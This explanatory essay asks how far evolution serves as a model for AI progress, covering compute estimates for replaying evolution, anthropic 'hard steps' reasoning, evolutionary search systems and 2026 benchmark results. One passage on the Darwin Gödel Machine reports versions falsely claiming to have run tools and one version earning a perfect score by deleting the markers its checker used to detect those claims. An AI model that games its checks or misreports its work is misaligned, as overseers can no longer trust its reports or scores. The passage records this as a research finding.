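In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a brain making two adjustments per second makes over 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. He calculates that once people could pass on what they had learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived.

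On this account, the leap happened because an enormous amount of learning had been lost during evolution, and culture reduced that loss. AI developers don't lose learning on that scale, because ordinary training has no slow outer search that builds a learner, lets it learn for a billion steps and then deletes it. Most of the computation goes into one large model, and each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from trial models that used between 1,000 and 10,000 times less computation, so the search over designs took little computation compared with the learning.

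Developers often start from fresh weights when they train a new model, which discards what the old one learned. But Pope argues that each leading model takes much more computation to train than the one before. If every new model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only about 11% as much as the newest (a tenth plus a hundredth and so on). Kept in full, what they learned would not produce a leap like the human one.

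Pope concludes that forecasters shouldn't cite human evolution as a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. He doesn't rule out very fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new data to train themselves on, but he thinks people should study those mechanisms directly.

Some critics replied that Pope was too sure about what had happened to our ancestors. Many animals pass on learned behaviour by imitation, so knowledge could already outlive the animal that learned it, and the important event may have been something else. One critic imagined a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits gave our ancestors a magical advantage. They could have had plenty of capacity to teach each other and still have waited ages for someone to hit on the string, after which everything would have changed suddenly. If culture needed a rare starting idea like that, AI development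 could see a similar sudden change. Pope has a reasonable answer, since other animals' traditions seldom build up over generations, but the objection shows that a large capacity to pass on knowledge may not be enough.

Another critic pointed out that if human abilities had grown smoothly over millions of years, people would have treated that as a reason to expect smooth progress in AI. The sudden growth that occurred must then be at least slight evidence against smooth progress. This is correct unless Pope's explanation is certain. Someone who is 80% sure of it should give the sudden growth in human abilities much less weight, but not zero.

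Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training, but he still expects something like the leap. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he says that lasting progress needs new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and the ability to keep building on them. He thinks Pope explains how people share ideas but neglects the other two requirements. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. They have, among other things, a sense of which ideas fit together, and that sense improves with use.

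A program can do something similar where it has a perfect way to check its results. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could teach itself chess because the rules determine who has won, and formal proof checkers can provide the same kind of test in mathematics. Byrnes sees no such test in law or military strategy. In January 2025 he thought that publicly available models could not select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one conversation didn't change their weights. He expected a later kind of AI to do so in every field, and thought the transition would probably be somewhat more gradual than a single training run.

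Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on evolution, which he replaces with an imaginary designer, Ev, who builds human brains 100,000 years ago, leaves, and comes back today. Her design hasn't changed, but humans now have nuclear weapons and video games. Pope's point about wasted learning doesn't refute this example, because the example concerns what a learner can do after its maker has finished. The example doesn't show how suddenly AI systems would gain the same ability, and Pope and Byrnes could settle much of that question by measuring how well systems build on their own earlier work.

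### Systems that use evolutionary search directly

A few AI systems copy evolution on purpose. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from its store of earlier programs, along with a few other good ones as examples.
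2. It shows them to a language model, which proposes changes to the parent.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It adds promising programs to the store, keeping some variety as well as the highest scores.

AlphaEvolve also improved on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to use 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it reduces the count from about 282 million to about 255 million.

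Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. A scheduling rule it found recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a faster way of doing one calculation cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The faster training is a small example of AI speeding up AI development, a mechanism Pope considers more relevant than anything in our evolutionary past.

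The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the same month, evolves a program that writes software. The program consists of a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and the surrounding code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, an archived version proposes a change to its own code, and the system tests the result on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark.

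The archive helped because some ancestors of the best version had scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only the best version so far would have discarded them, as natural selection tends to discard the less fit forms in a valley between two fitness peaks. The scoring was a weak point. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded versions that stopped falsely claiming to have run tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims.

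The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure for deciding what to change next. In 2026 Zhang and another group of colleagues built *Hyperagents*, a system that can also change this procedure, and applied it to tasks other than programming, such as reviewing papers.

All these systems use selection, but their variation is far from blind. A language model that proposes changes has been trained on a vast amount of human code and mathematics, and it can read the program it is changing. Suppose an improvement requires inserting ten particular characters at a known place. With 95 characters to choose from, random typing would need about 95¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁹, tries. A language model that proposes the right change 1% of the time would need about 100 tries.

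Selection still improves the results. The AlphaEvolve team got worse results when it removed the store of earlier programs and asked the model to improve the original program every time. It also got worse results when only a smaller language model made the proposals. So the system needs both good proposals and a way to build on the best of them.

Deutsch asked who supplied the knowledge in an evolved program. For AlphaEvolve, some of it came from the people whose code and mathematics the language model learned from. That doesn't account for the 48-multiplication method, which wasn't in anything they had written. But because the search drew on their knowledge, AlphaEvolve's success is poor evidence for what blind search can do. It is better evidence that a search needs far less computation when something intelligent suggests where to look, though so far only for problems where a program can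 score the answers.

### Proposals to borrow from development

In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that AI has copied too simple a picture of evolution. They compare current AI training to the Modern Synthesis, the dominant theory in 20th-century biology, which combined natural selection with genetics. That theory explains how genes spread through populations but leaves out how bodies grow. Evolutionary developmental biology studies how growth affects which new forms can arise. For example, if the growth of the limbs is linked, one mutation can lengthen all four legs.

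Erden and Faltings see a similar gap in machine learning, which adjusts huge networks in small steps with little organised structure inside them. They think this is why people can't understand or modify the parts of a trained network, and why a network tends to lose old skills when it learns new ones.

A network with two weights can show how training on a new task erases an earlier skill. Suppose one task requires the weights to add up to 3, and a second requires the first weight to be 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent on the first task brings both weights to 1.5. Training on only the second task then moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 1.5, because nothing in that training preserves the sum. The weights now add up to 2.5, so the network fails the first task. Weights of 1 and 2 would satisfy both tasks, and training on both together finds them.

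Engineers can mix old examples into the new training. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, replies that this becomes impractical for an agent that meets millions of different situations and has to store and repeat them all. He and Faltings propose learning systems based on three features of development:

- Regulatory connections let one part switch another on or off, as genes do.
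- Variation and selection take place within a single individual. A growing nervous system, for example, makes more connections than it needs and keeps the useful ones.
- Weak linkage means that parts influence each other through simple signals, so one part can change without disrupting the rest.

They present two designs that use these features and argue that both avoid major limitations of current methods. The designs make the proposal more than a loose analogy, but they would have to work at something like the scale of modern language models before they could compete with ordinary training. Species can also lose old abilities. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations have lost their eyes because selection stopped preserving them. Sutton calls the loss of old skills in AI "totally curable" and, according to Sequoia Capital, hopes to cure it by modifying the standard training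 method, without a new foundation in biology.

### What holds under every comparison

The choice of comparison changes what engineers still have to find. If evolution corresponds to training, they may already have a suitable search method and only need to run it well. If it corresponds to the engineers' work, someone must find a learning algorithm that can match what a person learns in a lifetime. If it corresponds to pretraining, they may have a good starting point but lack a way for the system to keep learning afterwards. The amount of computation to compare with evolution's also depends on this choice, since only the first comparison treats the whole of evolution as one training run.

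Under all three, nobody has to design the contents of the finished mind. Even Byrnes, who gives engineers the largest role, expects them to understand the learning algorithm but not every idea it produces.

Every comparison must also identify a source of feedback and a way to keep improvements. The feedback is whether an organism survives in natural selection, whether the model predicted the next word in language model training, and the output of a scoring program in AlphaEvolve. How quickly abilities grow depends on how much information each trial provides and how much of it is kept, and AI training differs from natural selection in both respects. Forecasters therefore can't use the history of our species to predict how sudden AI progress will be unless they also show that the same mechanism is at work.

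## How much search evolution needed, and how lucky it was

A forecaster can treat the whole of evolution as one training run and estimate how much computation it took. This would be a rough guide to what engineers might need if they had to find intelligence by search. Estimates differ by about twenty orders of magnitude, mostly because people disagree about what to count. Even with better counting, every estimate would still describe a single planet where the search succeeded, perhaps only by luck.

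The estimates give total computation in FLOP and speed in FLOPS. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition, and FLOPS means FLOP per second.

### Counting neurons

About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, but Shulman and Bostrom leave them out because these cells have no nervous systems. Testing each candidate usually takes the most computation in an artificial search, and testing a brain means running it. So Shulman and Bostrom count the neurons that a simulation would have to run.

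The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, so people had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

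To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a simulation must run a billion times faster than real time. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons at that speed takes 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ times the computing power needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The computing power needed for one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| How the simulation treats a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole replay |
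|---|---|---|
| As part of a simplified group of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| As a very simple unit | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| As many connected compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a thousand times too small. To get 10³¹, simulating each neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second, far less than their least demanding option.

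The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. At the 2012 rate of improvement, tenfold every 6.7 years, computers would need 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOPS (the low end of the printed range), about 120 to reach 10³⁴ (the corrected figure) and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴. The conclusion was borderline at the printed low end, but it holds comfortably with the corrected figure.

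### What a directed search could save

A directed search should need much less computation, because engineers could reward intelligence directly and avoid much of natural selection's waste. They might also be able to judge a candidate without simulating its whole life. If an hour of tests could replace a simulated year of life, that alone would cut the computation by almost four orders of magnitude.

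The K computer fell short of the power needed to replay evolution in a year by between 18 and 28 orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom mention possible savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of 5 or even 10 would still have left the replay infeasible. With savings of 25, the computer could have finished in a year using any neuron model except the most detailed.

Natural selection must have been much better than trying genomes at random. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ trials could cover every possible DNA sequence only up to about 66 letters long, and the human genome has 3.1 billion letters. Baum's estimate therefore already reflects a large part of the reduction in trials that selection achieved over blind guessing.

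### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which predicts when the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI) will become affordable. Transformative AI is AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based her forecast on six hypotheses about how much computation training would take, which she called anchors because each started from a biological quantity.

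Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that today's network designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so training will take as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons. Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. She assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that a typical one was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she estimates at 10⁴ FLOPS. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, and multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

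A worm seems a reasonable choice of typical ancestor for a person. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOPS, slightly more than seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ each. For most of the past there were no humans, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are computing speeds for a replay that lasts one year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. Multiplying by that time converts their corrected range to a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, so the low end is close to Cotra's estimate. This agreement is partly a coincidence. A nematode has only about 300 neurons, so Cotra's animals have about a thirtieth as many neurons in total as Shulman and Bostrom's, but she allows about 33 FLOPS per neuron, which offsets the difference.

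Cotra gave the evolution anchor, the highest of the six, a weight of only 10%. Her lifetime anchor starts from the computation one human brain does in 32 years, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this to a median of 10²⁷ to allow for less efficient designs. Three anchors based on artificial neural networks had medians from 10³¹ to 10³⁸, depending on how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

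All of evolution therefore took about 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one human lifetime. If Byrnes is right that engineers can design the learning algorithm themselves, they may need an amount of computation closer to the lifetime figure. They would need the evolution figure if they had to discover the algorithm by repeating evolution's search. For comparison, OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3.

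Later accounts give different figures for Cotra's anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, puts it at 10⁴⁵ FLOP without showing a calculation. Cotra's report gives a median of about 10⁴¹, as do the reviews that work through her numbers, so 10⁴⁵ appears to be a mistake. The retrospective mainly compares Cotra's forecast with actual AI progress, and this anchor made little difference to that comparison.

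### The cost of a world to live in

Cotra's calculation covers only brains. Sempere objects that nobody could work out how the neurons would fire without also simulating what the animals saw, touched and ate. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. Sempere doesn't know how large the error is, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude.

Sempere estimates that Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS. Running one game for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a trillionth of the 10⁴¹ FLOP needed for the brains. But a single game could not hold 10²¹ worms. Giving each worm its own copy would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, which is 50 million times the computation needed for the brains.

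A shared world would need less computing power. If engineers gave the environment as much as the brains, the total would only double, and they would have 10²⁵ FLOPS to spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Each square of 10 metres by 10 would get 2 × 10¹² FLOPS, enough to run about four copies of Minecraft. That might provide enough detail for dog-sized animals, but it is doubtful for worms that live between grains of soil.

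Simulating a world with accurate chemistry would take far more computation. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe a blogger's estimate for simulating life atom by atom. The blogger starts with 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover everything else, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that one FLOP is probably far too little because every atom affects others.

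These figures measure different things. The amount of computation that brains did in the past is a historical fact, even if nobody knows it precisely. The computation needed to get the same result on a computer depends on which parts of the world mattered, and Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest adequate world without much progress. Cotra expects environments to take substantially less computation to run than the systems that learn in them. This is plainly true of a language model, whose environment is a collection of text that people have already written. It is less clear for a search that starts from worms and has to produce minds by natural selection, so her 10⁴¹ is not a safe upper limit on the computation needed to replay evolution.

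### An estimate from sunlight

The forecaster Ege Erdil started from energy rather than a count of animals. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, the Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules from the Sun each year. Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, a year's sunlight could power at most about 10⁴⁷ erasures.

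Evolution came nowhere near that limit, so Erdil made four reductions:

- Each FLOP probably took between 100 and 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the limit.
- Most sunlight did nothing for evolution, which removes another factor of 100 to 1,000.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3, so each erasure costs 100 times as much.

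Together these remove between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The same figure appears in the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, which may have confused the two estimates, though nothing in it confirms this.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of living things. Using the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, they got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Using the rate for the whole body, which also uses energy for muscles and digestion, they got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They regard both as upper limits because most of nature probably computes less efficiently than people do.

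Their results are close to Cotra's, which is some evidence that she didn't badly miscount the animals. But both methods convert neural activity into FLOP, so an error in that conversion would affect both. The energy method also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, which may be large even for events that use very little energy, such as a leaf falling.

### The observation selection effect

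All these estimates assume that evolution's search would probably work again. This is hard to establish, and Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* explains why by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey.

If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it here is evidence that it isn't so hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because however rarely intelligence evolves, every creature that wonders about it lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when some facts have to be true before anyone can observe anything.

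Whether our existence is any evidence about how easily intelligence evolves depends on a disputed question in probability, for which philosophers have proposed two main rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

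Suppose the universe has ten million planets with life, and there are only two hypotheses about how often intelligence evolves on them. On Easy, it evolves on one in ten, so there are about a million civilisations. On Hard, it evolves on one in a million, so there are about ten. Someone considers the two equally likely before taking her own existence into account.

If she uses self-sampling, with civilisations as the reference class, she learns nothing from finding that her ancestors evolved intelligence. Every civilisation would find this under either hypothesis, so the odds stay even. If she adds self-indication, the odds become 100,000 to 1 in favour of Easy, because under Easy there would be 100,000 times as many civilisations she could belong to.

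She then discovers that her planet has clever animals only distantly related to her. Suppose 80% of civilisations would find this on Easy but only 20% on Hard. Under self-sampling, the probability of Easy rises from 50% to 80%. Under self-indication, the odds in favour of Easy rise from 100,000 to 1 to 400,000 to 1, which makes no practical difference because she was already almost certain. So the biological evidence matters mainly to people who reject self-indication.

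The size of the universe also matters. If Hard were true and there were only a thousand living planets, there would probably be no civilisations at all. The fact that anyone exists would then be strong evidence for Easy, even under self-sampling.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a hard hypothesis on which only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level intelligence. Even if the biological evidence favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, self-indication would outweigh that evidence. Yet self-indication favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but slowly, rather than as easily as possible. If intelligence always arose quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that their planet took 4.5 billion years to produce them. An older civilisation might also have colonised the Earth before we evolved.

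Many philosophers distrust self-indication because it settles a biological question with so little biology. It also implies that anyone who gives the slightest credence to an infinite universe full of observers like us should become certain of it. But self-sampling has strange results too. In the Doomsday Argument, it implies that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think, because we would be unusually early in a very long history. Its answers also depend on who belongs in the reference class, and there is no agreed way to decide that. A forecaster who isn't sure which rule is right shouldn't rely much on self-indication alone, so the biological evidence is worth examining.

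### Hard steps

The timing of our evolution is one kind of evidence that is still informative despite the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence appeared on Earth rather late in the time available. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared early. Since it didn't, Carter inferred that the typical time is much longer and that we were lucky.

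His model divides the path to intelligence into steps that must happen in order, such as the origin of life and then of complex cells. A step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Once the earlier steps are complete, a hard step has a small chance of happening in any million years, and that chance stays constant over time.

On most planets, at least one of the hard steps never happens. On the few where they all do, each step had to happen quickly, and we can infer very little about how hard it was from its date. A single hard step is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the habitable period. Two hard steps are like two random points on a line, taken in order, so on average they fall a third and two-thirds of the way along. In general, *n* hard steps divide a habitable period of length *T* into *n* + 1 gaps, each with an average length of *T*/(*n*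 + 1). The last gap runs from the final step to the end of the period.

Suppose a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years and needs two hard steps. The first takes 55 billion years on average and the second takes 5.5 trillion. The chance of completing both in time is about one-half × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or one in 20,000. The one-half is included because the steps must happen in the right order. On planets that complete both in time, each step takes about 1.8 billion years on average, even though the second is a hundred times harder, so the planet's history would look like steady progress and show no sign of luck.

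The Earth's remaining habitable time still limits how many hard steps evolution could have needed. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. If people appeared after about 4.4 billion years of a 5.5-billion-year period, the chance that *n* hard steps would all be complete by then, given that they were completed within that period, is (4.4/5.5)*ⁿ*. This is 80% for one step, 41% for four, 21% for seven, about 1% for twenty and 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight.

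So brain evolution can't have consisted entirely of hundreds of separate improbable improvements. The total luck required could still be enormous, because the model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step might succeed on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The model also implies that several hard steps are unlikely to have happened recently. If there were five, and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the other four could have fallen anywhere in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is then about 0.5%. This may be somewhat encouraging for engineers, who already have computers and so probably don't need to repeat early steps such as the origin of complex cells.

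### What luck adds to the bill

The hard-steps model can also give an estimate of how much more compute a reliable search would need if evolution on Earth was lucky. In the two-step example, a search would have to cover 20,000 planets to expect one success. At 10⁴¹ FLOP per planet, that is 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

One long search would need less computation than many short ones because it keeps the steps it has already completed. The two steps together take about 5.56 trillion years on average, or 1,010 habitable periods, so a single uninterrupted run would take about 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil used similar reasoning, along with Hanson's model of how civilisations spread through space, to estimate that the correction is at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's anchor to at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

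Erdil also argues that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the last 10 million years, since hard steps would typically be hundreds of millions of years apart. This conclusion seems premature, because several hard steps are unlikely in such a short time, but the model allows for one, which could be the arrival of human intelligence.

### Did the planet set the pace?

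In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright argued in *Science Advances* that there may have been no hard steps at all. Complex life needed suitable temperatures, nutrients and, above all, oxygen, and for most of the Earth's history the air had too little oxygen for large, active animals. On their account, each major kind of life evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Humans came late, they argue, because the planet took so long to become suitable rather than because human evolution depended on an unlikely accident.

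People often identify hard steps by looking for innovations that seem to have arisen only once, such as complex cells. Mills and colleagues reply that similar innovations may have arisen several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out without a trace. The first success may also prevent later ones by taking the available food and space.

Slow changes in the environment don't by themselves rule out hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered such delays, including the time microbes took to fill the air with oxygen, and found that they tighten the limit on the number of hard steps. If 2 billion years of the habitable period were spent waiting, the hard steps had only 3.5 billion years in which to happen, and they finished after 2.4 billion. The chance of seven steps finishing that early falls from 21% to about 7%, but a few extremely hard steps would still fit.

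If oxygen set the pace, Carter's coincidence still needs an explanation, because oxygen itself took so much of the Earth's habitable period to build up. Perhaps it usually takes much longer, in which case the Earth was lucky in its chemistry rather than its biology. Mills and colleagues propose ways to find out, such as looking for oxygen on other planets and for signs that supposedly unique innovations happened more than once.

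If a lack of oxygen delayed evolution, AI development could avoid that delay, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen to build up. The delay would hardly change the evolution anchor, though, which counts only the time since the first nervous systems.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Moravec used clever animals to argue that intelligence is easy to evolve. The selection effect makes these animals more important evidence, because every civilisation must find intelligence among its own ancestors but is not guaranteed to find it in other lineages.

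The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual signals and tool use. Crows and elephants belong to other branches. The elephant line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, and elephants use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

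So evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use. This rules out a range of hypotheses on which intelligence might have been hard to evolve. This stretch of evolution is also probably the part that matters most to AI, since engineers need to design something like a brain, not a cell.

The evidence is weaker if the cases aren't fully independent. Large-brained birds and mammals both flourished after an asteroid impact killed the other dinosaurs 66 million years ago, so one chance event might help explain the intelligence of elephants, crows and people. It is harder to see how the impact would explain the intelligence of octopuses, which evolved in the sea.

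Luck could also have come earlier, in something all these animals share. The Earth's geology and position in the Solar System might be unusually favourable, though it is hard to see why an engineer trying to build intelligence would need the same conditions. It would be more worrying if nervous systems took unusual luck to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom treat them as having evolved only once, although some biologists think that comb jellies, a group of simple sea animals, evolved theirs separately. Models of single neurons predict the neurons' behaviour well, but may miss something important.

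The shared advantage might be something nobody has noticed. The eyes of people, octopuses and flies all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, which their common ancestor already had, even though their structures are so different that they seem to have evolved separately. The wormlike ancestor may likewise have had an obscure feature that made its descendants' brains easy to enlarge, and that feature may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

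An octopus might also have a kind of intelligence that can't be scaled up into general intelligence. Making Deep Blue bigger would not have turned it into a general thinker. If octopus or crow brains work on similarly limited principles, we can learn little about minds like ours from their repeated evolution. Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, but this doesn't show that octopus or crow brains could be scaled up in the same way, because their layouts are very different.

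Other animals provide no evidence that the step from crow or elephant intelligence to human intelligence is easy. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once on Earth, but this may be because the first species to reach it prevents others from evolving it. People have driven many large animals to extinction and may have helped to eliminate the Neanderthals. Most civilisations might therefore be alone on their planets even if clever animals often evolve human-level intelligence.

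Shulman is left with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems, evolution may have been lucky to produce an ancestral brain that was easy to extend, or there may be one hard step between clever animals and people. If the luck came early, Shulman suggests, human-level AI might follow mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI with little warning. If the hard step came last, engineers could match a chimpanzee's intelligence and then make no further progress for a long time.

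## What AI progress up to 2026 shows about building without a theory

Nobody can rerun evolution to find out how much its success depended on luck, but AI research is a second search for intelligence that people can observe as it happens. If a theory has to come first, systems built without one should stall well short of human ability, whereas if search is enough, they should keep improving as engineers add computation.

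### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) expected the second outcome. He thought 70 years of AI research had followed one pattern. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress slows. Eventually, a more general method that makes better use of cheaper computing power overtakes theirs. Sutton expected two such methods, search and learning, to keep improving as computing power grows.

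In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Go researchers spent years trying to avoid large searches by using special features of the game, and made far more progress once programs searched on a large scale and learned by playing against themselves. Sutton also cites Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, but that case is less clear because Deep Blue's programmers had also built in a lot of chess knowledge with help from grandmasters.

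Computer vision later provided a test of Sutton's argument. In 2019 the best vision systems were still convolutional networks, which have an insight about vision built into their wiring. The next year Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers that mostly lacked it. Trained on 1.3 million pictures, the transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million they did slightly better. The built-in insight was most useful when examples were scarce, much as Sutton would have predicted.

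His lesson is about knowledge of particular subjects, such as chess or speech. Somebody still has to find the general methods, and he doesn't claim that this can be done without understanding.

Sutton doubts the common view that language models are the lesson's greatest success. In 2025 he told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge. He expects them to run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

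Supporters of the bitter lesson can credit computation if language models keep improving, and Sutton can blame human knowledge if they stall. Because the lesson fits both results, it predicts very little about language models. Sutton's own version is easier to test because it implies that a system trained on experience alone will eventually overtake language models. So far, such systems have done best in games and other tasks with a clear score.

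### Gains during 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules, and even the aim, by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model at the launch in March scored 0.50%, and two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

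In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That test used the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with the scores from the spring.

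With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the other harness, so better memory helped more than extra reasoning did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Thomas had said that an external memory enlarges the set of ideas a system can reach, and engineers evidently didn't need a theory of creativity to provide a better memory.

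ARC Prize also measured how many actions a player needed. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median for each level among those who completed it. On the harness with better memory, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems could solve. Astra also invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were and what it planned to do. The shorthand looks like computer code, so Astra may have adapted habits it learned from programmers.

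By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares it with its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on several benchmarks, two of which are in the table.

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Unfamiliar games with no instructions | 0.50% (best model, March) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
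| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming | 56.3% (Fable 5.1) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) |
| RoboDojo | Controlling a simulated two-armed robot | 27.6% (Fable 5.1) | 64.9% (Fable 5.2) |

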